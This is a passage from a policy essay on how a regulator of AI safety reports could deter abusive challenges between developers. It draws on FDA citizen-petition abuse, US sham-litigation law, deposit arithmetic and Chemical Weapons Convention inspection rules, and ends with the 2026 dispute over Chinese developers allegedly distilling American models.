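That rate depends partly on how mixed decisions are counted. In 23 cases the FDA granted part of a petition and denied the rest, and Carrier and Minniti classed 17 of these as denials in substance. In one of them, the FDA refused to require extra testing of generic versions of an eye drug but agreed to disclose which test methods it would accept. Even if every mixed decision counted as a success, the success rate would be only 24%.

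The timing is also suspicious. For 39% of the brand-name drugs involved, a petition arrived within six months of the end of a patent or another exclusive right, and the FDA granted 2% of these late petitions. Bayer filed one the day before its patent on a contraceptive device expired. A new discovery could explain a late petition, but this seems unlikely in an example from *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*. Mylan, which sells the EpiPen, petitioned against a competing device in January 2015, although it had probably known its details for more than four years.

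Competitors' challenges to American advertisements have almost exactly the opposite record, since at least part of the advertising failed in 92% of the cases decided on their merits in 2025. Among other differences between the two systems, an advertiser has to prove its claims, while the FDA's own scientists were already reviewing the generic drugs. But much of the contrast is probably because an advertiser can normally keep running its advertisement during the case, so a challenger gains little from prolonging a case it expects to lose.

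### What the law changed

In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health. It also gave the agency 180 days to answer such petitions, which it cut to 150 in 2012. Petitioners must now certify when they learned of the problem and disclose any unfavourable information they know.

The law didn't work at first. The average number of petitions rose from 27 a year to 34, according to an earlier count that Carrier and Minniti cite. Congress had let the FDA quickly reject a petition if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face, but a decade later the FDA had never used this power. A petition doesn't show why it was filed, and most petitions contain something that sounds plausible.

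The FDA may also have held back some approvals until it had answered the petitions against them. It approved six generics on the day it denied the petition against them, and another 17 in the same month as the denial. The FDA doesn't count a delay if it answers within the 150 days, so outsiders can't tell whether it would otherwise have approved the drugs sooner.

Punishing abusive filings after the event was slow. ViroPharma made 46 filings about a single drug, 24 of them citizen petitions. The FTC sued in 2017, alleging that the campaign had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years before.

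In September 2019 the FDA announced that it would refer petitions whose main purpose was delay to the FTC and identify them in its reports to Congress. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* shows a large fall in petitions. In the year to September 2023 the agency received four petitions and approved 782 generics, and it says petitions delayed none of its approvals.

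The FDA thinks its announcement may have helped, but the decline seems to have begun earlier. The agency resolved 21 petitions in fiscal year 2018 and 8 in fiscal year 2019, which ended in the month of the announcement. A draft of the new policy had come out in October 2018, and the ViroPharma suit may also have made companies more cautious.

Because of the legal deadline, the FDA must put these petitions ahead of other work, including other petitions that may raise more important safety concerns. A deadline for answering challenges to AI safety reports could similarly take laboratory time away from random retests. The regulator should reserve some of the laboratory's time for those retests, however many challenges arrive.

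### The American test for a sham

American law generally protects a company from antitrust liability for asking a court or agency to act, even if it hopes to hurt a competitor. Shams are not protected, and in 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court set out a two-part test for identifying sham lawsuits. First, the suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits". The court considers motive only if the suit is baseless, and then asks whether the company was using the process, as opposed to its outcome, to interfere with a competitor's business.

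The case began when eight film studios sued a Palm Springs hotel for breach of copyright because it rented films on videodisc to its guests. The studios lost. The hotel argued that the suit had been a sham, but the Court disagreed because other courts had ruled for copyright owners in similar cases, so the studios could reasonably have hoped to win. Their motive therefore didn't matter. The Court also warned judges not to conclude that a case was unreasonable just because it failed.

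This test would protect a challenger with a new but reasonable argument, so it would be a good way to decide whether to impose a serious penalty on an AI developer, but a poor way to decide which challenges to discourage. A challenge with a one-in-ten chance of success may not be baseless, yet it can be worth filing for the delay. Justice Stevens raised a related problem in a separate opinion, where he thought a suit could be unreasonable even if the company expected some success, when that success was insignificant. For example, Firm B might be right about one trivial figure in Firm A's report and hold up a release over it.

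Motive is also difficult to prove. In June 2021 the Supreme Court declined to consider whether judges may infer a bad motive from the fact that a suit was baseless, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021). A US Senate bill, *S. 1095* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would help the FTC deter sham drug petitions. Under the bill, a referral from the health department would create a presumption that a petition was part of a sham series, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1095 (119th) Bill Overview*.

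### Deposits and delay

A regulator does not need evidence of a challenger's motive if it makes weak challenges unprofitable. Suppose a challenge costs Firm B $1 million to prepare and brings in $10 million of new business if it succeeds. The challenge also delays Firm A's release, which earns Firm B $3 million whether or not the challenge succeeds. A weak challenge with a 10% chance of success then earns Firm B an average of 0.1 × $10 million + $3 million − $1 million = $3 million. Without the delay, it would earn nothing on average.

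The regulator could require a deposit, which the challenger loses if the challenge fails. A weak challenge fails 90% of the time, so a deposit of D costs it 0.9D on average. The deposit deters it if 0.9D is more than 3, which means a deposit above $3.33 million. In general, if p is the chance of success, W the value of winning, L the value of the delay and c the cost of the challenge, the deposit has to exceed:

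(pW + L − c) ÷ (1 − p)

The table compares this weak challenge with a sound one that has a 70% chance of success. The amounts are average gains in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Weak challenge | Sound challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Release waits, no deposit | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Release waits, deposit of 3.4 | −0.06 | 7.98 |
| Release goes ahead, no deposit | 0.00 | 6.00 |
| Release goes ahead, deposit of 0.5 | −0.45 | 5.85 |
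| Release goes ahead, deposit of 3.4 | −3.06 | 4.98 |

The sound challenge pays under every rule. However, if the release goes ahead and the deposit is $3.4 million, a challenger needs about a 33% chance of success to break even. The regulator might well want to hear a challenge with a 25% chance of exposing a serious danger, so it shouldn't set the deposit higher than it needs to.

Removing the delay is the better remedy, because the value of delay varies so much. If delaying Firm A's release were worth $30 million to a rival, the deposit would have to exceed $33 million to deter an abusive challenge. That deposit would also deter a sound challenge that caused no delay, by turning an average gain of $6 million into a loss of about $4 million. If releases go ahead during a challenge, a small deposit is enough.

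The regulator should therefore let Firm A's release proceed unless it decides for itself that the public needs protection in the meantime. Congress gave the FDA a similar rule. The FDA's experience suggests that the rule needs checking, so the regulator should publish the date each release would have gone ahead without the challenge. The disadvantage is that some faulty models will stay on the market, or reach it, while the regulator assesses the challenge.

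Besides delaying Firm A, Firm B might use a challenge to create bad publicity or learn Firm A's secrets. Confidential proceedings limit the publicity, and a neutral laboratory protects the secrets. Firm A still has to pay for its defence, but the regulator could order Firm B to cover that cost if the challenge turns out to be baseless.

Better testing would deter weak challenges too, because some of them succeed only through the laboratory's mistakes. If more careful work cut the weak challenge's chance of success from 10% to 2%, the challenger would lose $0.8 million on average, even without a deposit, if the challenge caused no delay. If it still caused delay, the challenger would gain $2.2 million on average. In McAfee and colleagues' model, rivals never abuse the antitrust laws if the court is accurate enough.

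McAfee and colleagues also found that a government can set a fee that a rival will pay only if its accusation is true. Without the fee, the government would learn little from an accusation, because the rival would make it whether or not it was true. Paying the fee shows that the rival expects to be proved right. The scheme fails if the rival can sue on its own. An AI developer that could sue over the same statement as false advertising could avoid paying the regulator's deposit and still get the publicity.

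### Small challengers

A deposit of $3.4 million means little to the largest developers, but a company with $2 million in the bank can't pay it, even if its challenge is sound and would earn far more on average. The company could try to borrow the money, but a lender would need to be able to judge the evidence.

A small company may also gain less by winning. If winning is worth $2 million to it and there is no delay, a sound challenge earns 0.7 × $2 million − $1 million = $0.4 million on average. A deposit of $3.4 million would turn that into an average loss of about $0.6 million. With a deposit of $0.5 million, the company would still gain $0.25 million on average.

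The regulator could instead keep the deposit only when a failed challenge was also baseless. Suppose it recognises half of the failed weak challenges as baseless and wrongly judges 5% of the failed sound ones to be baseless. If challenges still delayed releases, the deposit would have to rise to about $6.7 million to deter the weak challenge. The average cost to a sound challenger would fall from $1 million to $0.1 million, but the challenger would have to put up twice as much cash. This is another reason to remove the delay first, since the regulator could then combine a small deposit with a lenient rule for returning it.

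It could also scale the deposit to the challenger's revenue. Challengers would have to disclose who was paying them, to stop large developers from filing through small ones. Small companies may also file challenges for their own commercial advantage. McAfee and colleagues' classic example of strategic litigation is Utah Pie, a small Salt Lake City firm that sued three much larger companies when they began selling frozen pies there, and won in the Supreme Court.

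### When every developer has faults of its own

These filters don't help if nobody files. Suppose Firm B has a sound challenge against Firm A worth $6 million, but its own safety report has a serious fault that Firm A could expose. If there is an 80% chance that Firm A would reply with a challenge costing Firm B $10 million, Firm B would lose $2 million on average by filing. If Firm A makes the same calculation about Firm B, neither files, even though they haven't coordinated their reports or agreed not to challenge each other.

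A year without challenges might mean that the reports are good, or that every developer has too much to lose from a dispute. The regulator can use random retests to judge which is more likely.

Lighter consequences would make firms less afraid of a reply, as they probably do for the telephone companies that challenge each other's advertisements. In the example, if a reply cost Firm B $5 million instead of $10 million, filing would earn it $2 million on average. The regulator could also reduce the penalty for a fault that Firm B discloses and repairs before it files. Firm B would then have less to fear, and the regulator would learn about Firm B's fault as well as its rival's.

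Challengers could also file anonymously. The regulator would know who the challenger was, and would still check its finances and hold its deposit, but Firm A would not know who had filed. If Firm A has four rivals and picks one at random to retaliate against, the chance that it retaliates against Firm B falls from 80% to 20%, and filing earns Firm B $4 million on average. The evidence may reveal that Firm B filed, since engineers often recognise one another's tools. Even if Firm A can narrow the suspects to two, filing still earns Firm B $2 million on average.

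A drawback of anonymity is that Firm A can't point out that its accuser is biased or has made false accusations before, so the regulator would have to consider this on its behalf. Firm A might also respond by challenging all four rivals, though the public would benefit if those challenges were sound.

### Researchers, customers and a duty to report

University researchers have no commercial model for Firm A to attack in return, but Firm A can still close their accounts or stop funding their work. Customers see how a model behaves in real use, which test engineers may not, but a company that has built its own product on Firm A's model may not want to publicize the model's faults.

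Outsiders may not take part just because they are allowed to. Carrier and Minniti reasoned that if drug petitions were serving their purpose, public interest groups and rival generic companies would file a significant share of them. Together, these groups and companies made up only 10 of the 118 filers. One obvious difference is that a brand-name company, unlike a public interest group, can earn a fortune from a petition.

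The regulator could pay researchers for evidence that its laboratory confirms. If a sound investigation costs $1 million and has a 70% chance of success, a reward above about $1.4 million makes it worthwhile. A weak investigation with the same cost and a 10% chance of success would need a reward above $10 million. Any reward between those amounts attracts the sound investigation but not the weak one, so the regulator doesn't need to require a deposit. Most useful evidence would cost much less than $1 million to produce, and the rewards could be proportionally smaller.

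The law could also require developers to report serious faults they find in a rival's model. Firm A would have less reason to punish Firm B for a report that Firm B had to make. The duty would cover faults that both firms share, which Firm B would otherwise prefer not to report.

A duty to report dangers found in a rival's model could discourage developers from testing it. Suppose testing Firm A's model is worth $2 million to Firm B because it helps Firm B plan its own products. If the duty adds an expected $3 million in retaliation and legal costs, Firm B will stop testing. The duty should therefore cover only serious dangers, and Firm B should be able to report them confidentially. Developers would probably still run some tests on rivals' models, because they like to publish comparisons when they launch their own.

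It would be difficult to prove that Firm B had found a fault and said nothing, although inspectors might come across the evidence while examining its records for another reason. Rewards for researchers look more promising than a duty to report, because they don't depend on companies that would rather stay silent. The two can be combined, though, since a developer's engineers may recognise a danger that outside researchers would miss.

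### Challenges between countries

An international agency would have to deal with governments as well as companies. A government might want to slow down a foreign developer for military or economic reasons, and could encourage one of its own companies to file a challenge. Deposits would do little to stop this, since a government that valued a six-week delay at $30 million could easily cover the $33 million deposit. An inspection might also interest its intelligence services, since inspectors could see a foreign developer's chips, security measures and unreleased models.

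Governments may suppress challenges too. For example, a government negotiating a trade deal might tell its developers not to embarrass the other country, and the agency would have no way of knowing what the developers had found.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* has safeguards against abusive requests for an inspection, but they are untested because countries have been reluctant to request one. The treaty organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all the Council's members, and neither the country that requested the inspection nor the country to be inspected may vote.

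Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on the 41-member Council. If the accusing and accused countries both have seats, nine of the other 39 members can let the inspection go ahead by refusing to vote against it. This prevents an accused country from blocking a justified inspection with the help of a few allies, but it also means that nine allies are enough to protect an abusive request. The rule allows some abuse in order to make obstruction difficult, which is reasonable when the evidence might be a chemical that someone could move overnight.

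The Council also reviews the case afterwards. If it finds that a country abused its right, it has to consider whether that country should pay some of the costs. If the inspected country agrees, the country that requested the inspection may send an observer, who can come from a third country. The inspected country may also protect sensitive information unrelated to the treaty.

An AI agency could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a three-quarters vote can block an inspection, but it could allow more than 12 hours for the vote if it first ordered the developer to preserve the model and its records. Its technical staff should decide whether a filing is complete, because government delegates would probably vote with their allies. The laboratory should be in a third country, and the accused developer's rivals shouldn't supply observers. A country with a less urgent concern could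 first ask for an explanation, which the convention requires the other country to give within 10 days.

Companies' and governments' interests can overlap closely, as a dispute over copying shows. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using distillation to copy American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of the same thing, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also presented the copying as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow its competitors.

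Chinese officials have rejected such accusations as groundless. In response to an earlier accusation in 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained some of them. Other critics replied that American developers had themselves trained models on people's work without permission. This makes the American companies less sympathetic as accusers, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese companies broke the rules.

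An international agency would find it hard to judge whether the copying happened. Anthropic holds the account records, and it might not want to reveal how it traced the accounts to particular companies. Without those details, the accused companies can't properly answer the accusation. The agency could leave the copying claim to the courts and consider any claim that the resulting models lack safeguards. DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download many of their models, so a laboratory in a third country could test those models without relying on either side's records.
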